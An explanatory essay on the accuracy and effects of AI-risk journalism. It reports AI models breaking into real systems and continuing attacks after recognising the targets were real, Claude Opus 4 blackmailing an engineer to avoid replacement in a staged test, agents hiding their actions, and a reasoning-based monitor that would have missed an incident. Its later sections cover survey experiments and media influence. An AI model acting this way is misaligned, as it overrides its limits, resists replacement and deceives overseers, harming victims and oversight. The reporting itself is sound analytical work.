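The new evidence came from experiments on the records of the incidents. Researchers edited the record of the incident in which Mythos 5 published the malicious software, making it clearer that the internet was real, and then restarted the model from points partway through. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to read them as signs of a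 real system.

In July, a careful reporter could have raised some doubts that the models' behaviour was an innocent misunderstanding. In Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5's written reasoning described publishing the software on the real internet as "NOT okay", and another model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking in all four of its runs after its reasoning identified the target as real. Nolan reported that Opus 4.7 had carried on after apparent evidence that its target was real, and quoted a security researcher, Charlie Eriksen, who was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. But it took experiments to show that the stated belief had little effect on the behaviour, and in July only Anthropic had the full records.

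In July, Anthropic also took comfort that its newest model was the one that stopped attacking, and Nolan and Axios both reported that it had stopped. In September, the company found that the same model kept attacking in most re-runs, so the stop may have been luck.

The frequency of the behaviour is harder still to convey. Four of the five reports gave the size of Anthropic's first review, about 141,000 test runs. Six of those runs, or roughly one in 23,500, involved a break-in. That ratio doesn't show how often a model would break in when it had a live connection and an exercise it could not solve. In Anthropic's simulation of that situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company was cautious about these numbers, partly because the models kept stating, correctly this time, that the reproduction was simulated.

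The Reuters report of September 9 left out those percentages. It described both biased reasoning and recklessness, but as recurring "problems" rather than as misalignment. It also said that Anthropic had labelled the earlier incidents an "operational failure", without adding that Anthropic now considered that label too lenient. A reader could reasonably conclude that the label still stood. Repeating it made the models look less dangerous than the evidence justified, after the July errors about escape had exaggerated the danger.

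### From one case to an error rate

Five reports on one event are not enough to estimate an error rate, let alone to rank specialists against other reporters. Nolan, the reporter who most clearly counts as a specialist, gave the fullest account but also opened with the most misleading claim.

Health researchers have shown how to measure exaggeration on a larger scale. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. When a press release exaggerated what animal research implied for people, 86% of the news stories did too, versus 10% when it didn't. This is a correlation, but it suggests that much of the exaggeration readers blame on journalists starts with the institution that did the research.

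The same method would need some changes for AI. A company's blog post often serves as both the press release and the only scientific account, so coders would sometimes have nothing independent to compare it with. They would also have to weight errors by their consequences, since otherwise Nolan's slip about who had detected the break-ins would count as much as the claim that the models broke out. Comparing specialists with generalists would require many events and coders who did not know who wrote each story. Nguyen and Hekman's comparison of newspapers with technology outlets measured tone, which does not show whether a story is accurate.

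### A staged blackmail and an imaginary drone

Stories about experiments are especially easy to distort, because researchers deliberately create unusual situations. In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. Emails in the scenario revealed that the company would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic also explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and that when the model had other options, it tended strongly to use milder methods such as pleading with decision-makers.

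TechCrunch's headline was *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*. Someone who saw only this headline on social media would probably have thought that real engineers had tried to switch off a real system and received threats. The article itself explained that the company was fictional and that Anthropic had designed the scenario to make blackmail the model's last resort. The BBC's story also mentioned that the model's choices were restricted.

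The 84% is also easy to misuse. It is the frequency of blackmail in one extreme scenario and gives almost no indication of how often a customer would encounter it, just as a crash test doesn't measure how often cars hit walls. The result is still informative even though the researchers staged the scenario, because, like a crash test, it shows what happens if the worst conditions arise.

*Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), a follow-up by Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies. WIRED's *Why AI Breaks Bad* made the role-play clear by presenting this kind of experiment as a stress test in which Claude played "Alex", an AI that managed a company's email. The artificial setting belongs in the story because a model can behave very differently when it says it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and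 in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. The 2026 break-ins are a reason not to assume that what the model wrote about its situation caused the difference.

A reader could correct a bad headline about the blackmail case by checking the original document, but that was not possible with the best-known false story in this field. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who oversaw AI testing at the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When its human operator sometimes refused permission to attack, the drone killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

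Vice and many other outlets reported this as a test that the Air Force had run. The Air Force denied it, and Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation. Even in the original version, no real person was in danger, but some readers took the headlines to mean that a drone had killed someone.

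The reporters represented their source fairly well, but they were wrong to publish a striking claim without first asking the Air Force who had run the test, when, and with what software. A specialist might have been quicker to ask, because an experiment like that would normally leave a paper or at least a team willing to discuss it. The underlying idea did have some basis, since AI researchers had long observed systems that earned points in ways their designers had not intended. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible. An invented example of a real problem is particularly hard to correct, because people who take the problem seriously have less reason to doubt the example, and sceptics can use the retraction to dismiss the problem as well.

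### Checking a company's account

Outsiders can sometimes add to what a company discloses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote a 91-page report based on partial access to company data. According to the Reuters story on KSL, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated separately, found that about 700 AI agents had worked together in the attack and had often tried to hide what they had done.

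Reporters occasionally uncover incidents themselves. About a week before Anthropic's September assessment, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and several other sites, an incident OpenAI had chosen not to disclose. The takeover may have been easier to discover because the wiki was open to the public.

Reporters had fewer sources for the Claude break-ins. Anthropic did not name the victims, the other company involved was Anthropic's contractor, and nearly every fact in the July stories came from one blog post. An independent check had to wait for METR, which signed an agreement giving it access to Anthropic's records and staff.

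As with the Claude break-ins, the evidence for claims about advanced AI risk is often held by one company, so even good journalists will tend to repeat that company's mistakes. They can still attribute each claim, report the details that fit badly with it, and return to the story when the company revises its account.

### Can an AI go rogue?

Some of the disagreement over accuracy is about whether to describe AI systems in human terms. On September 23, 2026, the AP Stylebook, a guide that many American newsrooms follow, posted that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand", according to *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026). The Stylebook told journalists to avoid anthropomorphism, meaning language that attributes human thoughts, feelings or intentions to machines, and to explain instead what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom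 it could affect. The AP had itself used such language eight weeks earlier, when Chan's report on the Claude break-ins referred to OpenAI's "rogue models".

Anika Collier Navaroli defended the AP's position in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, published that October. Navaroli described a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment or become superintelligent. The comparison works well against "superintelligent" but is less persuasive against "rogue", because a child who used the Wi-Fi to break into three companies would be doing something the parents had not allowed, and many people would want a word for that.

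Navaroli's better argument, about responsibility, is that when companies describe their products as if they were people, journalists who copy them leave out the flaws that people designed into the system. The coverage of the break-ins supports this. "Claude broke out of its cage" mentions only Claude and omits that Anthropic and its contractor left the test connected to the internet.

"Rogue" is a problematic word partly because it has two meanings. It can mean that a system pursues goals of its own, as in science fiction, or only that it does something its operators did not authorise. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own in the break-ins, because they attacked every target in pursuit of the exercises they had been given. The second meaning is a fair description, although the prompts had not specified which systems were off limits. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude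 isn't "perfectly aligned"* used "went rogue" in its headline in early September, which readers could have taken either way. An accurate story could use the word if it made clear which meaning applied, but headlines seldom have the space.

Describing AI in human terms can make it look more or less dangerous than it is. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November 2026 opinion article for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, Davis argues that attributing intentions and emotions to machines can exaggerate the threat. In July, the most misleading use of such language was reassuring. Anthropic wrote that Claude believed it was in a simulation, which made the break-ins look like honest mistakes, but whether Claude held that belief later came into doubt.

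*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) offers the most ambitious replacement vocabulary. It sorts human terms into categories such as cognition, emotion, communication and agency, and suggests substitutes. A model's "goal" becomes a "success condition", a "hallucination" becomes an "undesirable output", and a "chatbot" becomes a "conversation simulator". It also recommends changing "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT", so that the people are the ones acting. Bender and Inie concede that some of the alternatives are clunky.

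Some of these suggestions would improve news writing without any drawback, especially making the user, rather than the software, the subject of a sentence. Others take a side, such as replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they say they like for its "suitably gross" acronym. A newspaper that used this phrase would be ridiculing the product, and many readers would not know what the phrase referred to.

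The AP's critics objected mainly to its certainty. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style guide should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, said people routinely use mental language without meaning it literally, and pointed to an AP film review in which the robot Optimus Prime mourns and loves. Dean Ball of OpenAI went further and argued that AI systems clearly do think and understand. He considers a definition of thinking bad if it excludes a system that can solve Millennium Problems, some of the hardest open questions in mathematics. All three work for companies that may benefit if people see their products as minds, but that doesn't make Rozenshtein's objection wrong. The AP could have advised against these words without claiming to settle the philosophical question.

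The break-ins are a good test of the worry that a strict ban on mental language would hide real behaviour, because the facts are detailed and the temptation to use such language is strong. A reporter could write that Anthropic's software, running a practice exercise, broke into three organisations' real systems because two companies had left the exercise online. That sentence has no mental verbs, names those responsible and is shorter than most of the openings published in July. A reporter could describe the later experiments just as plainly, by writing that researchers added evidence that the systems were real and the model attacked them at much the same rate.

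The ban is harder to follow when reporting Anthropic's more worrying finding, that the model's written statements might not have matched its internal state, though the company said its evidence for this was weak. The public should know if such a mismatch is possible, because people who supervise AI systems often rely on what the systems write. Anthropic tested one monitor that relied on the model's writing, and the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A journalist could describe all this without the word "believe", but would need some way to separate what a model states from what it computes. "The model claimed to be in a simulation" does this fairly well, but an editor who applied the AP's rule strictly might strike out "claimed".

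The AP's practical advice therefore seems sound as a default but too rigid as a prohibition. A mental verb does little harm when the next sentence describes the behaviour behind it, but a lot when it replaces a description of the conditions, as "broke out" did. The amount of harm depends on whether "rogue" leaves readers with different beliefs than "misconfigured" does, and only an experiment on readers can establish that.

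## Does reading about AI risk change what people believe?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a word like "rogue" changes what readers believe about an AI incident. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, suggests that such language may make speculative dangers more vivid, but its causal role needs further study. Most experiments have instead varied which danger people read about. Reading a few headlines about catastrophe makes people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but doesn't reliably make them less worried about immediate harms. There is much less evidence that reading about catastrophe leads people to take political action. None of the experiments compared specialist AI reporters with other journalists, so they are evidence about AI news in general.

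### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test of the distraction hypothesis. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nobody took part in more than one study. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

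The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening text, one group about existential threats, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant. This design also leaves out most of what might distinguish a specialist's story, such as the reporting in the rest of the article.

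Participants then answered questions about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Because this "capability" question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, Hoes and Gilardi also asked, from the second study on, how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average answer.

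| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
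| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69, so three or four would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

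The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, as if one reader in four had moved up a point and the rest had not changed. The result appeared in February and again in June, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, although it was weaker on the ten-point scale. The change in belief is still limited, because someone can think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one in the next ten years.

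Six of the seven results for immediate harms were increases. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. On its own, that result would give the distraction hypothesis some support, but Study 3 found a slight rise and is the better test. It was larger, and its participants rated every statement about each kind of risk, while those in Study 2 rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Judging from its p-value, the Study 3 result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

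In Study 3, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harm would mean the end of humanity. The ten-point scale may have too little room at the top to show the difference, or people may find it hard to take the scenario literally.

### Individual concern and institutional attention

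These experiments are good evidence against the distraction hypothesis as applied to individuals, which holds that each reader has a fixed amount of concern, so worrying more about extinction means worrying less about biased decisions. Readers may instead judge AI as a whole, so that a new reason to fear it makes the other reasons more believable. The 0.18-point rise in Study 1 fits this explanation, but the corresponding rise in Study 3 was not significant after adjustment.

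The test is less conclusive about which dangers people prioritize. Participants could rate one danger highly without rating another lower, and the main analysis uses those ratings. The control group also read no headlines. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about fraud. To measure the effect of that substitution, we would need to compare the participants who read about existential threats with those who read about immediate harms.

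Institutions face stricter limits on their attention than readers do. Suppose a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings on technology in a year. If it spends six on loss of control after a month of stories about extinction, it has four left for everything else, even if every member is as worried about fraud as before. A survey of readers could not detect this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise interprets the findings as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, which leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

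Hoes said only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. To test whether the same is true of institutions, researchers would have to count hearings, bills or grants before and after a surge of stories about extinction, then separate the effect of the stories from the effect of whatever prompted them.

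### Arguments, experts and rebuttals

Unlike a headline, a full news story usually contains an argument, an expert and somebody who disagrees, and each could change the effect on readers' beliefs.

In 2021, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compared a "social progress" message with a "Pandora's box" message, which warned that AI could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read the optimistic message and 55% among those who read the warning. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The messages were one sentence long and most people then had little experience of AI, so the small effect is weak evidence of how a detailed article would affect readers today.

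Longer arguments do not always persuade either. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey in which Americans read different arguments that AI could be disastrous. On average, they rated all the arguments, including a control, within a point of each other for how compelling they were. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best at raising people's estimates of the danger, and the appeal to expert opinion did worst. This is awkward for news coverage, because a report that a famous scientist is worried is essentially an appeal to expert opinion.

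AI Impacts noted that adding counterarguments to the survey reversed the direction of the effect, and the mere existence of a rebuttal may have been enough to do this. Reporters routinely quote a sceptic for balance, so if the survey result is right, a balanced story about catastrophic risk could leave readers no more worried than before, or even less worried. But the survey's organisers called it a "casual little survey", and the idea still needs to be tested in a proper experiment with news articles.

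People who already know the field may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study in which AI experts read articles about AI safety. ("P(doom)" is a common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Afterwards they were slightly less inclined to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They rated an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell most favourably.

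### From belief to action

People who believe in a danger may still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages about AI would make people act. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to press for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk, so they were looking for an effective campaign rather than studying journalism.

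In a survey on October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas in an ordinary survey they might rate everything highly. The jobs theme ranked first, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

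The existential risk messages could still have had an effect, since some theme has to come last. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to write about a subject, and a single message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health. The test shows that extinction is a weak opening for a campaign, but it doesn't show that Americans are indifferent to catastrophic risk. Weapons of mass destruction were a separate theme that did better than existential risk, and an AI-assisted attack with such a weapon would also be a catastrophe involving mass death.

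Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to three psychological tendencies: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

We should be careful about applying the result to news. A campaigner can talk about jobs instead of extinction if that works better, but a reporter who learns that a model has escaped its test environment should publish the story whether or not it persuades anyone. News stories are also longer than test messages, include opposing views and come from outlets that readers may have chosen and trust. A story that helps someone understand a danger has succeeded even if that person never signs a petition, but it would count as a failure in a message test.

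Search data give some idea of how people respond to actual coverage. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by leading scientists and executives, and that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches rose in August 2025, when news outlets reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This fits the view that concrete harms engage people more. But searches are volatile, as the researchers acknowledge, and the lawsuit over Raine's death came at about the same time as the coverage.

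Messages about AI risk may be able to combine concrete harms with catastrophic ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups from July and August 2026, in which participants recorded their reactions to such messages. The case for safety guardrails that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children. It then described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is. The OpenAI incident was a real event that reporters had just covered, and campaigners had no such example in 2023.

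Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a much larger experiment on support for government action, though it concerned jobs rather than catastrophe. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. In the control group, which read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised support by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

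Every statement, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for specific policies such as regulation and retraining. So part of the effect may come from bringing up the subject, which is closer to agenda-setting than to persuasion.

Overall, reading one of the statements made people less willing to sign a petition. About 43% of all participants said they intended to sign, but only around 3% did when given the link. This gap is also a reason to discount the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which measured what people said would move them. Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI. If so, coverage could shift opinion on policy and still put little pressure on legislators.

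### Experiments with real news outlets

Survey participants read what researchers give them and know they will be asked questions afterward. Two projects, neither about AI, came closer to ordinary news reading by working with real outlets.

For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025), Anand, King and colleagues worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. Between December 2022 and October 2023, they invited visitors to take part in a study and showed participants a researcher-controlled copy of the homepage. Some saw a true item, such as a report that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, while others saw a false version saying it had risen. As soon as a participant scrolled or clicked, three questions appeared. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards. They repeated the experiment with items on unemployment, renewable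 energy and the gender pay gap, for a total of about 15,200 participants.

The items had a very large effect on knowledge. Among people who saw the true item on crime, 68.5% answered correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. The effect on attitudes and policy preferences was close to zero for all four subjects. Readers who had just read that crime was rising felt no less safe walking alone after dark.

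If AI news works the same way, a report that a model broke into three companies will teach readers that it happened, but may not change whether they want regulation. There are two reasons to doubt that the parallel is this close. First, people judge their safety at night largely from experience of their own neighbourhood, and nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe. Second, the policy questions were only loosely connected to the news items. The question after the crime story was about facial recognition in public places, and a change in the crime rate doesn't settle whether to allow it.

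The statements that shifted policy views in Battiston and colleagues' study argued for a remedy, while the German items only reported a fact. Columnists might therefore influence readers' views on AI policy more than reporters do, but confirming this would require an experiment with both kinds of article.

The German results also make accuracy look more important. Most people who saw the false item gave the wrong answer, so a headline claiming that Claude "broke out of its cage" probably left many readers believing that it had. The source's reputation made only a limited difference. When the same items appeared as sponsored content from an unknown site invented by the researchers, the effect on knowledge of crime was 23.7 points, compared with 33.3 when they appeared as the news site's own stories. This suggests that a new AI newsletter could inform or misinform its readers almost as effectively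 as an established outlet.

King and colleagues measured public discussion rather than individual belief. Between October 2014 and March 2016, they ran a field experiment 35 times in which American outlets published articles in randomly chosen weeks. On average, publication led to 13,166 additional Twitter posts in the articles' broad policy area, only about 10% of a normal week's volume.

More people took part, so the increase did not come just from enthusiasts posting more often. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles. That may not mean anyone changed their mind, because the articles could have prompted people who already agreed with them to speak up.

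A major newspaper might have a much larger effect. King and colleagues also looked at surprise stories in the New York Times, without randomising them. One about fracking and drinking water was followed by a one-day jump of more than 300% in posts on water quality. A scoop by a specialist AI reporter could have a similar effect, but the fracking story appeared when little else was happening in its field, which is now rare in AI.

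The field experiment also provides some of the best evidence on how long effects last. Posts rose by about 19% on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth. Beliefs can persist after discussion fades, so we cannot infer from this how long readers stay worried. None of the experiments on AI messages described here seems to have included a second survey weeks later, so we do not know how long the quarter-point change that Hoes and Gilardi found lasts.

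### Why polls can miss an effect

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI has stayed at around 60% in various polls, despite years of prominent warnings. They take this as a sign that talk of existential risk has not mobilised the public, but flat polls are weaker evidence of that than they seem.

Suppose 30% of adults see a story about a dangerous AI system, and the story raises the share of them who are concerned by 5 percentage points. If it has no effect on anybody else, the national share rises by 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points.

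If a polling firm interviews 1,000 randomly chosen adults before a story about AI risk and another 1,000 afterwards, it can't reliably detect a change in concern of less than about 4 percentage points. When about half the population is concerned, the standard error of the difference between the polls, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 2.2 points. A difference has to be roughly twice that, 4.4 points, to be statistically significant at the usual level. If only 30% are concerned, the threshold is 4.0 points. The polls would miss a true change equal to the threshold about half the time.

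In this example, the two polls would show a statistically significant rise only about one time in ten. About one time in four, the second poll would show lower concern than the first, and a journalist might report that the story had no effect on the public. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the firm would need to interview more than 17,000 people for each poll.

Polls are often less precise than a simple random sample of the same size, because pollsters weight the answers to make their samples resemble the population. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for its 1,007 likely voters, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample. Two such polls would have to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The same limits apply to the polls taken around a widely reported resignation in September 2026.

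Experiments can detect smaller effects because everyone in the treatment group sees the material, and the control group answers at the same time. An experiment would measure the full 5-point effect in the example, instead of 1.5 points. But it doesn't show how many people would have read the story in ordinary life.

The national effect could be larger than in the example if readers talk about a story with people who never saw it, as the Twitter results suggest they may, or smaller if readers' concern fades before the second poll. The effects of many stories might also add up. Three stories that each raised the national figure by 1.5 points, with no fading, would together produce a change that two polls had a fair chance of detecting. A trend over several years is therefore more informative than a comparison of the weeks before and after one article, although the longer period also includes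 more events that could have changed opinion.

The wording of a survey question can change people's answers far more than any message about AI has in an experiment. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI systems when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, but 63% chose a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation.

Polls also give very different impressions depending on whether they ask people to agree with a statement about AI risk or to rank AI against other concerns. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June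 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Agenda-setting theory concerns how people rank issues, so a test of whether reporters have put catastrophic risk on the public agenda should ask people what matters most, without mentioning AI. Interviewing the same people before and after a major story, and asking whether they had read it, would make small changes easier to detect.

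## Have companies and policymakers acted on what AI reporters published?

A news story can influence a company or a legislature without changing poll results, because only a few people have to read it. Companies have changed course within days of several stories about AI. The clearest cases are those in which a reporter had obtained a document the company wanted to keep private. There is much less evidence that coverage has led governments to act on catastrophic risk. Politicians have repeated warnings from the press and demanded action, but they also hear about AI from advisers, lobbyists and AI companies.

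The table lists four stories that drew a quick response.

| Story | First response | Time after publication | Did those who responded point to the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Roose on Bing's chatbot, New York Times, February 16, 2023 | Microsoft limited the length of chats | One day | No, it blamed long chats that confused the model |
| Kelsey Piper on OpenAI's exit agreements, Vox, May 17, 2024 | Sam Altman apologised and promised new documents | One day | Indirectly, by discussing the same clauses |
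| Jeff Horwitz on Meta's chatbot rules, Reuters, August 14, 2025 | A senator opened an inquiry | One day (Meta changed the rules before publication) | Yes |
| Madison Mills on ceding control to AI, Axios, November 25, 2026 | Dario Amodei rejected the idea | Same day | Yes |

Like most case histories, these four are biased towards stories that had an effect, so we can't use them to estimate how often reporting works. Companies can also ignore a story or attack it. After NBC News reported in 2025 that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, the company complained about who had paid the reporter (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). We can still check whether the people who acted in the four cases had other reasons to do so.

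### Bing's chat limits

Roose's column is the best known of the four stories, but the evidence that it changed anything is the weakest. *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) reported that the chatbot had declared its love for Roose. The next day, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*.

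Microsoft was already moving in that direction. Its announcement referred to an earlier statement that very long chats could confuse the model. Early that Friday, Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that the company was considering limits. The article also described a Washington Post exchange in which the chatbot called itself "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist. Mollman (2023), also in Fortune, thought Roose's conversation was perhaps the most prominent example of the chatbot's strange behaviour, but it was one of several. Reuters linked the decision to reports by "some media outlets", not to any single article.

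Microsoft didn't mention the press when it explained the limits in a post the following week, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*. It attributed them to "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model, and said it was testing the product in public to find such cases. Roose's two-hour chat may well have been one of them. Microsoft could have discovered the fault without him by examining its own records of long conversations, but the coverage could have made the fix more urgent, since a company is less likely to delay fixing a flaw that has embarrassed it on the front page.

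The change was also brief. By Tuesday Microsoft had raised the limits to six questions per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. By March 25 they had reached 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Microsoft explained that many users wanted longer chats back. Press reports, including Roose's, probably hastened a restriction the company was already considering, and users' complaints then helped loosen it.

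### OpenAI's exit agreements

The case for influence is much stronger with OpenAI. On May 17, 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the company's terms for departing employees. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). For many of them, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

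Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X the next day. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he had not known about the provision and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". Vox added a note to Piper's article recording his promise to change the paperwork.

 

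Piper then published a follow-up based on OpenAI's own documents, including incorporation papers signed by Altman that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity. The papers were hard to reconcile with his statement that he had not known. On May 23, six days after the first story, OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from the clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised not to cancel former employees' vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

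This case meets most of the conditions for showing influence. The fact was secret by design, the response came at once, and it dealt with the same clauses. The conclusion holds whether or not Altman's claim of ignorance was true, because he either learned something important about his own company from Piper's report or was pushed by it to fix something he had been willing to leave alone.

OpenAI faced other pressures too. Two leaders of its safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and Getahun presented those departures as context for the story in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Bloomberg also reported that employees had been raising concerns since the Vox article. This suggests that the reporting had an effect because it showed current staff what might happen to their own equity, and OpenAI needed to keep them.

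Legislation took longer and had more causes. In May 2025, about a year after Piper's first report, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report dangers or lawbreaking at AI companies. By then, current and former employees had published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public, and whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. Piper's reporting gave supporters of such laws a vivid example, but a California bill had already proposed some protections for AI workers in February 2024, three months before the Vox story. California enacted protections in September 2025.

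The exit agreements are relevant to advanced AI risk because they could silence people who had worked on safety at the company and might know things about that risk that outsiders did not.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, generate false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the investigation as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

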